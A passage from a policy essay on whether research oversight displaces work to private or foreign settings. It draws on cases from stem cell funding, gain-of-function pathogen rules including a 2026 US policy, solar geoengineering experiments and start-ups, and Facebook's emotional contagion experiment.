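Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They analyzed 79,939 articles on stem cells, including 1,847 on human embryonic stem cells, and 13,813 on RNAi. They counted publications instead of citations to founding papers, and their data ran to 2010. They classified other countries as "flexible" or "constrained" based on their embryonic stem cell policies, and most of the constrained countries made the research illegal.

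| Share of the world's publications | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was at least as high in embryonic stem cell research as in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy did not significantly affect the total amount of this research in the United States, apart from a brief lag in the early 2000s.

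The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both teams found an early dip and a later recovery. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a fall of more than half during those years would hardly show in the decade's total of 1,847. A three-year delay could still matter a great deal to someone with a disease that the research might have helped to treat, or to a young scientist choosing a career.

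Vakili and colleagues also found that the work moved within the country. Publications rose quickly in states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006, and fell in states that never did. California eventually produced 30% of American publications in the field, and Massachusetts 12%. Some of this would have happened anyway, because both states were already centers of biology.

The evidence that Americans sought out partners in countries with flexible rules is weaker. American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the other fields. But flexible countries also published about five times as much embryonic stem cell research as constrained ones, compared with about one and a half times as much in the other fields, so Americans may have worked with them more often because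 they had more potential partners there.

The policy had its clearest lasting effect on the creation of new cell lines, the work it targeted most directly. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists did relatively less of this work after 2001, while scientists in countries with flexible rules did more. Even here the reduction was only about 6%, and studies that created new lines made up less than a tenth of publications on human embryonic stem cells.

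The table also suggests that a ban reduces research much more than a limit on funding does. Constrained countries produced 28% of other stem cell research but only 11% of embryonic stem cell research. The United States, where embryonic research remained legal and private money was plentiful, shows no such gap.

### Whether the stem cell work escaped review

The 2001 policy limited funding according to when the stem cells were created. It did not add any review of whether a particular project was safe or ethical. Scientists who turned to private donors were looking for money, and there is no sign that they wanted to avoid an ethics committee. The case therefore shows how easily scientists can change funders, but is only indirect evidence of how they respond to strict review.

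Neither team recorded what ethics review the research received after it moved. Much of it stayed at wealthy American universities, where scientists still answered to the same institution and probably often followed the same review procedures, since many universities apply them regardless of who funds the work. Abroad, a country counted as "flexible" if it allowed the research, even if it supervised the work closely. Britain was in this group, although British law has required a license for every research project on human embryos since the early 1990s.

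The move away from federal funding probably changed the physical risks little, since scientists handled the same kinds of cells in the same kinds of laboratories. For people who objected to destroying embryos, private funding made the practice no better. The policy kept taxpayers from paying for something many of them thought wrong, but it did not prevent embryos from being destroyed.

### The 2014 pause on pathogen research

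Some biologists alter a virus or bacterium to learn which changes would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. People often call this "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers much harmless work. Supporters say these experiments help predict which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Opponents fear that an altered pathogen could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

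In *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found wide agreement that the riskiest pathogen experiments pose dangers to safety and security. It also found that these experiments had added to knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that experts disagreed about how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The debate became public in 2012, when federal officials had to decide whether two teams should publish bird flu experiments that the government had funded. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of employees to anthrax. That fall the Obama administration paused new funding for studies expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasted until 2017, when an anonymous committee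 at HHS began reviewing such proposals one at a time.

Scientists interviewed for Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) mostly described research that was delayed or abandoned. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant on hold for a few months, although he considered the strain he studied low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. Seema Lakdawala, who opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, cut back her research on dangerous pathogens. Two years later, biosafety officers there brought police to seize a shipment of weakened flu viruses, which the officers mistakenly thought were subject to special controls. The FBI also called her. The university said it had followed its procedures. Lakdawala told Undark she now avoids work that might bring such trouble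 again.

Another scientist, who spoke anonymously, applied for an NIH grant in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. Outside experts judged the proposal worth funding, but NIH sent it to the special committee. The team spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template. In July 2024 the committee turned the proposal down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The scientist pointed out that other countries don't have these rules, and asked who would do such work if American-funded teams did not, and under what rules.

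The scientist stated the worry about displacement clearly but gave no example of a project that had moved. The people in Undark's cases all waited, gave up or chose safer topics. They are a handful of scientists with reason to resent the rules, so we can't tell from their accounts how much research the pause delayed or prevented.

### The 2025 order

On May 5, 2025, after years of dispute over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, other countries of concern, and anywhere else with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready.

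Trump's stated concern was a kind of displacement paid for by the government. In the order, he accused the previous administration of funding research in countries where the United States had little oversight, and warned that this could spread dangerous work to places without adequate safeguards. The order directed agencies to require each grant recipient to certify that it does not run, join or fund research abroad that breaks the order. This condition goes further than the EU's rule for work outside its borders, because it can cover projects that the funder isn't paying for.

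NIH acted quickly. It refused new applications for gain-of-function research with due dates after May 7, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June it suspended 40 existing projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

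The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than a year. In the meantime, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted, it was unclear whether older policies still applied to research the 2024 policy was meant to cover.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The government released the new rules on July 28, 2026, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

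- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

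The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Earlier rules focused on listed pathogens or those that could cause a pandemic, but the new definition can apply to any biological agent. The policy separately bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Agencies may pay for other potentially threatening work abroad only after assessing whether the institution can oversee it properly.

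Research that merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and it can still receive federal money after several layers of review. The lead scientist must first declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, it then goes to a single national body, the independent third-party review body, which advises the agency on whether the research is banned.

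The body includes experts in biology, medicine, safety, security and ethics, and should normally finish a review within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents. In a public health emergency or for urgent national security work, it can have 30 days or less. Ninety days would be much shorter than the two and a half years the anonymous scientist waited, but it is only a target, and it doesn't include the time a team needs to prepare its case.

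Because the system relies on honest declarations, the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. This penalty is severe for a university with a large medical school and may encourage administrators to be stricter than the policy requires.

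NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that suspended projects would stay on hold until the review body existed and agencies had published detailed guidance. Agencies had 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the body and 120 days, until November, to publish the guidance.

### Work without federal money

The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that accept federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences projects against the policy's definitions, whoever funds them. Once a year they must report to their main federal funder any privately funded work that is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy does not require them to stop such work, but they are "strongly encouraged" to develop procedures for doing so.

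A professor at a federally funded university could therefore continue a banned project with a donor's money, as stem cell scientists did after 2001. But many universities would probably refuse. They would have to report the work to the agency that supplies much of their research budget, and they could lose that money over an error in a report. Universities also had a reason to support stem cell research, because it attracted donors and prestige, and few would expect either from an experiment that the government has officially called dangerous.

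A company or private institute with no federal funding has even fewer obligations. The policy strongly encourages it to adopt similar oversight, and failing to do so may affect its chances of receiving federal grants or contracts later. That gives little incentive to a company that never intends to apply. Federal law still controls who may possess, use or transfer certain especially dangerous agents, whoever pays for the work. The main requirement such a laboratory avoids is advance review of whether an experiment's benefits justify its risks.

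The government acknowledges the gap in the policy's first footnote, which says that new legislation is necessary to stop all such research by US entities and that a working group will explore ways to manage privately funded work. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on this research, along with any necessary legislative proposal, within 180 days. More than a year later, the policy still left the matter to the working group.

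The ban also doesn't cover purely computational research, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Scientists may develop models and software, and even use them to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in the laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but it did not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

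This boundary makes sense if the danger comes mainly from the physical organism. It makes less sense if the design itself is dangerous, because a design is far easier to move than a laboratory. A team could do the computational part openly in the United States and leave the experiment to someone the policy doesn't cover.

### Critics and the government's reply

Most critics of the 2026 policy fear that useful research will stop. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) argued that the definitions were too broad, that the line between dangerous and "potentially" dangerous research was unclear, and that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.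 Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, made a similar case in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

Some supporters of tighter control also had doubts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has pressed for stricter rules since 2014, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to chill all research related to infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* includes both comments.

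These are predictions that research will be abandoned. The argument that it will move elsewhere has had less attention, although the anonymous scientist's question applies even more strongly to a ban than to a slow committee. ASM's claim about preparedness is plausible for the tuberculosis and antibody projects, which seem far from the dangers the policy addresses. The claim is harder to assess for the riskiest experiments, because experts still disagree about how much those have contributed to vaccines and treatments.

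The government replies that the ban is narrow and that most research will continue. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and that the policy reserves the closest scrutiny for work with extraordinary risks. The policy states that it does not prohibit essential medical products or defenses against biological weapons. Bhattacharya's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also presents the restrictions on work abroad as a way to strengthen safety worldwide.

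Those restrictions partly address the worry about displacement, since an American team can't use a federal grant to pay a laboratory in a country of concern. The administration has also urged other governments to adopt similar limits, which would leave fewer places for the work to go, but the policy gives them no particular reason to agree. It also doesn't restrict foreign teams that have their own money.

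### Nobody has measured displacement in pathogen research

There appears to be no published study of whether the 2014 pause, or any later rule, moved pathogen research to private or foreign laboratories. An analyst could start with the method Furman and colleagues used, and compare American and foreign work on influenza and the coronaviruses, which the pause covered, with work on viruses it did not cover.

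Such a study would be harder than the one on stem cells. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the government on the bird flu papers, estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest experiments, only a handful of them in the United States. With so few, one retirement or one new building could look like the effect of a rule. The COVID-19 pandemic also greatly changed coronavirus research everywhere from 2020. Private and military laboratories may publish little, so work that moved there could look abandoned.

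One advantage of having so few laboratories is that an investigator could follow each one and its staff individually. The work also requires secure buildings and trained people, which limits where it can go. A well-equipped foreign institute could take over a project much more easily than an amateur could. Whether the move made the project more dangerous would depend on that institute's precautions, and a lapse there could harm people worldwide.

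Official records offer little help. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risks of research on dangerous pathogens, including privately funded work, but no such body existed by December 2025. The annual reports required under the 2026 policy should show some private projects at universities, but only at institutions that take federal money. The reports will also begin after the ban, so there will be no earlier figures for comparison.

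Any increase in research abroad after 2025 could have causes other than the pathogen rules. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes scientists who left because of delayed grants and political interference. One of them, who moved to Finland, studies how climate change affects seafood, which no pathogen rule covered. People who earned physics doctorates in the United States in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. A virologist who emigrated in the same period might have left because of the pathogen rules or for the same reasons as the physicists.

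## Solar geoengineering: a cancelled university experiment and private start-ups

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting a small fraction of sunlight back into space. In the best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would release fine particles high in the atmosphere, which would cool the Earth as a large volcanic eruption does.

According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), climate models show that a large program could start to lower the global temperature within months. It would also change rainfall, in ways the models can't yet reliably predict for each region. The particles might damage the ozone layer, and they soon fall out of the air, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming it had offset could return very fast.

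Few teams have tried to test solar geoengineering outdoors, so researchers can trace each project individually, which nobody has done for pathogen research. In March 2024 Harvard University cancelled the field's best-known experiment, which had spent years under review by an outside committee. Two start-ups were already at work by then, with no comparable review. The dates and the people involved mostly suggest an explanation other than displacement, although the events look like displacement at first.

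### What Harvard planned

Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch led the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). According to the Keutsch Group, which ran the project, a balloon would rise to about 20 kilometers and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. Propellers on the balloon would create a plume about a kilometer long and 100 meters wide. The balloon would then move slowly through the plume, for more than 24 hours if possible, and measure how the particles behaved and changed the chemistry of the air.

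The researchers wanted to know whether calcium carbonate was safer than sulfates, the particles that volcanoes produce. Sulfates destroy ozone and heat the stratosphere. Laboratory results suggested that calcium carbonate would do less of both, but it doesn't occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would react there. The team also suspected that existing computer models made solar geoengineering look better than it is.

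The release would have been almost harmless. If the team had used sulfate instead, it would have released less than a typical airliner does in one minute of flight. The team was also unusually open about its work. It refused anonymous donations, and its main staff promised not to patent anything from the experiment.

### The advisory committee and the Swedish flight

Harvard set up the outside advisory committee in 2019, several years after the researchers began designing the experiment. The team promised not to fly without the committee's recommendation. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* lists the five parts of the review: engineering safety, finances, legal questions, scientific merit and "societal engagement", which meant consulting the communities the research might affect.

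The fifth part made this review much broader than an IRB's. The committee had to listen to people who objected mainly to the long-range effects of the research, which most IRBs do not consider.

The first flight would have tested only the balloon and its equipment and released no particles. The team scheduled it for June 2021 near Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic. It said it chose Sweden because an American balloon operator had cancelled an earlier agreement and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, no other US company could offer a suitable launch that summer, not because it wanted to escape American rules.

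Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. The Saami Council, which represents them, learned of the flight from another Indigenous organization, not from Harvard, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute. In February 2021 the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to demand that it cancel the flight. They argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

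*SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) reported both sides' accounts. Keith said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to talk to the council after it raised concerns. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the council's vice president, acknowledged that the test flight carried limited risks. The council refused to meet because it opposed such experiments anywhere and feared that others would treat a meeting as a negotiation over terms.

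At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was due to launch the balloon, called off the flight with Harvard's agreement. The committee recommended waiting until it had consulted people in Sweden. Keith said the team was considering a move to the United States, but the balloon never flew there either.

### How far review ended the experiment

The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, reports that Keutsch announced on March 18, 2024, that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and that Harvard expected to reuse the equipment for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering. Keutsch told reporters it was time to focus on other kinds of research in the field. Keith was running a program at the University of Chicago by April 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) interviewed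 him.

There is no sign that the committee rejected SCoPEx. At most, it recommended a delay, and the Swedish company could have backed out under public pressure even without the committee. But according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, written by a former chair of the committee, the committee had made the flight depend on a consultation that never took place. The Saami Council refused to talk, so it is hard to see how anyone could have met that condition in Kiruna.

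Public opposition was probably the main cause of the cancellation, although review added to the delay and Keutsch made the final decision. The way Harvard organized the review made matters worse. Talati, who co-chaired the committee, wrote that Harvard had created it "a bit too late" and had intended it for an experiment in the United States. The former chair recalled that critics saw the committee as an afterthought, or as a way to justify a project already under way.

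Two other outdoor projects support this reading. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop a University of Washington cloud-brightening study from spraying salt water off an old aircraft carrier. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* says the council had not known about the project until *The New York Times* announced it. Local opposition ended that experiment even though no lengthy review had delayed it. In Australia, a team working on cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef got consent from a local Indigenous organization, which sent an observer, and the work was continuing in late 2025. Australians had an obvious local reason to want that research, so the same approach might not have worked in Kiruna.

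### Make Sunsets

Luke Iseman, co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched his first two balloons in April 2022 in Baja California, Mexico. Newshub's *Geoengineering* (2022) reports that he described the company as part science and part provocation. Each balloon carried less than 10 grams of sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into reflective particles in the stratosphere. The balloons had no monitoring equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup releases sulphur particles into atmosphere to fight climate change*, so the company could not tell whether they had any effect.

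In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. According to techyes' *Mexico ban solar geoengineering make sunsets startup experiments*, the ministry objected that Make Sunsets had acted without notice or consent and that no international agreement governed such work. The company stopped its work in Mexico and began launching from Nevada and California.

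The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had identified the issue in 2023 but did not ask the company for information until April 2025. It then used its Clean Air Act powers to demand details, including where the launches took place and where the company got its sulfur dioxide, which can irritate the lungs and cause acid rain. The agency also said that Mexico had banned the company, a claim it later corrected, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

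Make Sunsets replied that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide and said it was open to regulation, according to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter review of the year. The inquiry came after more than 120 launches and did not stop them, as they continued until at least February 2026. The Harvard committee, by contrast, had examined a balloon flight in advance.

Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits". Each one pays for a gram of sulfur dioxide, which the company says will offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* reports that by November 2025 the company claimed to have sold more than 200,000 credits and launched more than 200 balloons. It also has venture capital funding, but *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 it had only enough cash for 13 more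 months. The launches may therefore end for lack of money before any regulator stops them.

### Stardust

Stardust Solutions is a much larger company. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, two of whom had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. By September 2026 it had raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Solar geoengineering start-up Stardust has raised $75m*). Britain's public research program on climate cooling, one of the largest anywhere, has a budget of about $78 million for 26 projects.

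The company is developing its own reflective particles, aircraft systems to spread them, and technology to monitor them. It hopes to sell these to governments, and it has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possible US contracts. It says it is doing research and development and has no plans to deploy the technology itself.

Stardust has disclosed its founders, its main investors and its general approach. Its particles are proprietary, while the SCoPEx team had promised open data and no patents. According to Poulin, it is unclear whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors, and critics complain about its lack of transparency. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reported that Stardust published its own rules for solar geoengineering in April 2026.

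A company can change the rules it writes for itself, even though they may be good ones. Stardust, which is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters near Tel Aviv, answers mainly to its investors and to the ordinary laws of the countries where it operates. It does not appear to need an outside committee's approval before a flight. Future government customers could impose conditions, but only once they were ready to buy.

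### The amounts involved

The table compares the SCoPEx plan with Make Sunsets' releases and with a much larger experiment proposed by the nonprofit Reflective. The later Make Sunsets total comes from SRM360's *Make Sunsets*, which classes the launches as non-scientific.

| Project | Material | Amount | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx, one flight | Calcium carbonate | 0.1–2 kg | No |
| Make Sunsets, Mexico, 2022 | Sulfur dioxide | Under 0.02 kg from two balloons | Yes |
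| Make Sunsets, since February 2023 | Sulfur dioxide | Over 140 kg from more than 160 balloons | Yes |
| Reflective's proposal, one release | Sulfur dioxide | About 10,000 kg | No |

Make Sunsets balloons have carried just under a kilogram each on average, within the range Harvard planned for a single flight. The company has released about 70 times the maximum planned for one SCoPEx flight. These amounts are tiny compared with what power stations and volcanoes emit, so Make Sunsets has probably done little physical harm. It has also produced little knowledge, whereas Harvard's team planned to measure the effects of its release, for more than 24 hours if possible.

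The more serious risk is what the companies might do later. Make Sunsets wants to expand greatly, and Stardust is building a system that a government could use on a planetary scale. Useful research may also need far larger releases than those in Harvard's SCoPEx experiment. Reflective proposes releasing 10-tonne plumes and using aircraft and balloons to follow each one for two to four weeks. The case for careful review would be stronger for an experiment of that size than it was for SCoPEx.

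### Did the research move?

Make Sunsets launched its first balloons 16 months before the Harvard team suspended its work and almost two years before Keutsch ended the project. Stardust was a year old when the project ended. The end of SCoPEx therefore cannot have prompted either company to start. Both started after the Swedish flight fell through in 2021, so the delay might have encouraged them, but there is no testimony that it did.

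The people and the work were also different. Keith went to another university, and Keutsch stayed at Harvard. Make Sunsets sent up gas without the instruments that were central to SCoPEx, so it was not continuing the Harvard experiment. Stardust's search for better particles is more like Harvard's, but different scientists started it, with different funding and the aim of making a product. By the usual tests for causation, such as timing and whether the same project reappears elsewhere, the start-ups' work was not displaced from Harvard.

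Make Sunsets' move out of Mexico is the best example of displacement in this case. Soon after Mexico's government announced a ban, the company resumed its launches in the United States, where the amounts grew from a few grams to more than 140 kilograms. As an American company, it might well have moved its launches home anyway, but the announcement did not persuade it to stop.

SCoPEx is better described as a case of careful researchers withdrawing while less careful people carried on. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who once ran Harvard's solar geoengineering program, thought the withdrawal was dangerous. He said that responsible researchers deciding against such work "gives ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*).

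Wagner's warning is more convincing as a point about knowledge than as a claim that SCoPEx would have kept the start-ups out. Good public measurements would make it easier for governments to check what a company says about its particles, and open research gives other scientists a standard to follow. The claim about start-ups is hard to support, because Make Sunsets launched before Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, and launching a weather balloon doesn't require a university laboratory.

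The ETC Group (2024), a campaign organization that had opposed SCoPEx from the start, drew the opposite lesson. It called the cancellation a victory and said Make Sunsets had admitted that its Mexican launches were based on Keith's research. On this view, academic work gives irresponsible actors ideas and respectability. Keith's earlier publications may have done so, but they remained available after Harvard cancelled the experiment. SCoPEx never released any particles, so it had no results for a start-up to copy. Cancelling it could at most deny future companies some data, which might have shown that the method was riskier than they claimed.

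Some careful researchers still work in the field alongside the start-ups. Harvard kept its solar geoengineering program, and the British program plans to fund a few small, controlled outdoor experiments. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Iceland on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

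### Secrecy and shared rules

Researchers who stay in the field may become more secretive. After the Swedish flight collapsed, Keith said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way." The former committee chair quotes him in Legal Planet and fears that others will reach the same conclusion after Alameda. A more secretive university project would still be backed by an institution, but people outside would have less chance to object before a launch. Keith's statement is one of the few in these cases in which a scientist says directly that scrutiny would change his behavior, though he was reacting to public opposition at least as much as to the committee.

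In August 2024, ten members of the committee argued in *Science* that standardized or centralized rules, in place before researchers plan an experiment, would reduce the tensions the committee members had faced (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*). Sikina Jinnah, the lead author, said the public should have a say even when an experiment will have no noticeable physical effect, because people care about where the research may lead (techyes, *Harvard solar geoengineering policy analysis science*).

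The SCoPEx dispute supports much of the case for a standing body. Such a body would not have had to invent its procedures while the team waited, and critics would have found it harder to accuse it of existing to approve one project. It could also have raised the question of consultation before the team arranged a balloon flight from Kiruna. But it would not have satisfied the Saami Council, which wanted no experiment at all, and opponents might have campaigned against the new body instead.

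Shared rules would narrow the gap between universities and start-ups only if they bound companies like Make Sunsets as well as universities like Harvard. Otherwise, the gap would stay the same or widen. Stopping a company from doing what Make Sunsets did after Mexico's announcement would also require international rules. Governments have considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither.

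## Experiments on online platform users: Facebook and the University of Zurich

Harvard's planned balloon flight and the start-ups' launches were too different to show how review affects the same research. Experiments on social media users allow a closer comparison, because companies and universities have studied similar questions on similar people. In January 2012, Facebook altered what almost 700,000 users saw to test whether emotions spread online. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit, a discussion site, to test whether it could change their minds. The Zurich experiment was the more deceptive of the two, although it was the only one an ethics committee examined.

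Companies constantly experiment on their customers through *A/B tests*, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Kohavi and Thomke wrote in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Booking.com each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. Many of these test small changes, such as the wording of a button, and outsiders seldom hear of them. Facebook's experiment on emotions became famous because the company published it.

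### Facebook's mood experiment

Facebook's software already chose which friends' posts appeared in each user's News Feed. For one week it also withheld some emotional posts from randomly chosen users, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. One group saw fewer posts containing a positive word, and another saw fewer containing a negative word. Each time a user viewed the feed, each post of the kind being reduced had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user.

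Each group needed its own control group because leaving out positive posts shortened the feed more than leaving out negative ones. About 47% of posts contained a positive word and about 22% contained a negative word, so leaving out 10% of the positive posts shortened the feed by 4.7%, and leaving out 10% of the negative posts shortened it by 2.2%. The software removed the matching share of posts at random from each control group's feeds, so that any remaining difference would come from the emotional content and not from the shorter feed.

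The researchers then counted the emotional words in the 689,003 users' own posts, which totaled about 122 million words. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the negative share fell by 0.07 points and the positive share rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect this small could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

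The study probably did negligible harm to a typical user, and its finding is weaker than the word "contagion" implies. Word counts can't distinguish "happy" from "not happy", and people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. But the effect could have been larger on someone with depression, even though the average was tiny, and the study did not look for this.

### Why Cornell's board did not review it

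Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been a researcher there. Cornell's IRB decided it had nothing to review. The university explained in June 2014 that Facebook had run the experiment on its own and that Hancock had seen only the results, not data on identifiable people.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. But Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. In July 2014 the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern. Its editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent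 and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor, described a loophole he called "IRB laundering". A university researcher could help design an experiment, let a company run it, and then work on the results without any board having reviewed the experiment. The two-part studies of crowdworkers that Kaushik and colleagues described would use a similar loophole.

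There is no sign that Facebook and Hancock divided the work to avoid review. The experiment did escape review, but only Facebook could change its feed, so the experiment would have taken place inside the company however quickly Cornell's board worked.

### Meyer's prediction

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought the outrage could do more harm than the experiment. She made this argument in *Nature* in July 2014, in *Misjudgements Will Drive Social Trials Underground*, written with five co-authors on behalf of 27 other ethicists. They argued that if it was wrong for Facebook to alter the feed for a study, it was equally wrong to alter it as part of its normal business, which the company did all the time. If those routine changes were acceptable, studying their effects and publishing the results could hardly make them worse. They also argued that penalizing Facebook for publishing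 would leave it free to keep experimenting for profit and deny everyone else the chance to learn from the findings.

Meyer later called the mistake behind the outrage the "A/B illusion". People see testing A against B as imposing a risk on users, but see giving everybody A as normal, even if nobody knows whether A is any good. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections could print the steps on the doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or try both at random to see which works better. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy on its own.

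Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), by contrast, found no special dislike of experiments. In *Critical Condition*, they asked people about experiments by companies and found that people objected to a test no more than to the worst of the versions it compared. This fits the Facebook case better, because one version hid cheerful posts from users, and few would have accepted that as a permanent policy either.

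The critics' main reply was about consent. Grimmelmann argued in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that accepting a website's terms of service is not informed consent, and that companies should meet the same standards as universities when they experiment on people. Meyer's comparison with ordinary business can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies routinely manipulate their customers' feelings, that may be a reason to restrain the companies rather than excuse the research.

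Meyer had a good answer to the charge that the experiment was reckless, since Facebook's usual changes might have exposed users to much the same thing. Facebook's failure to tell users afterward is harder to defend, because it could have told them once the week was over and let them withdraw their data without spoiling the result.

### What platforms did next

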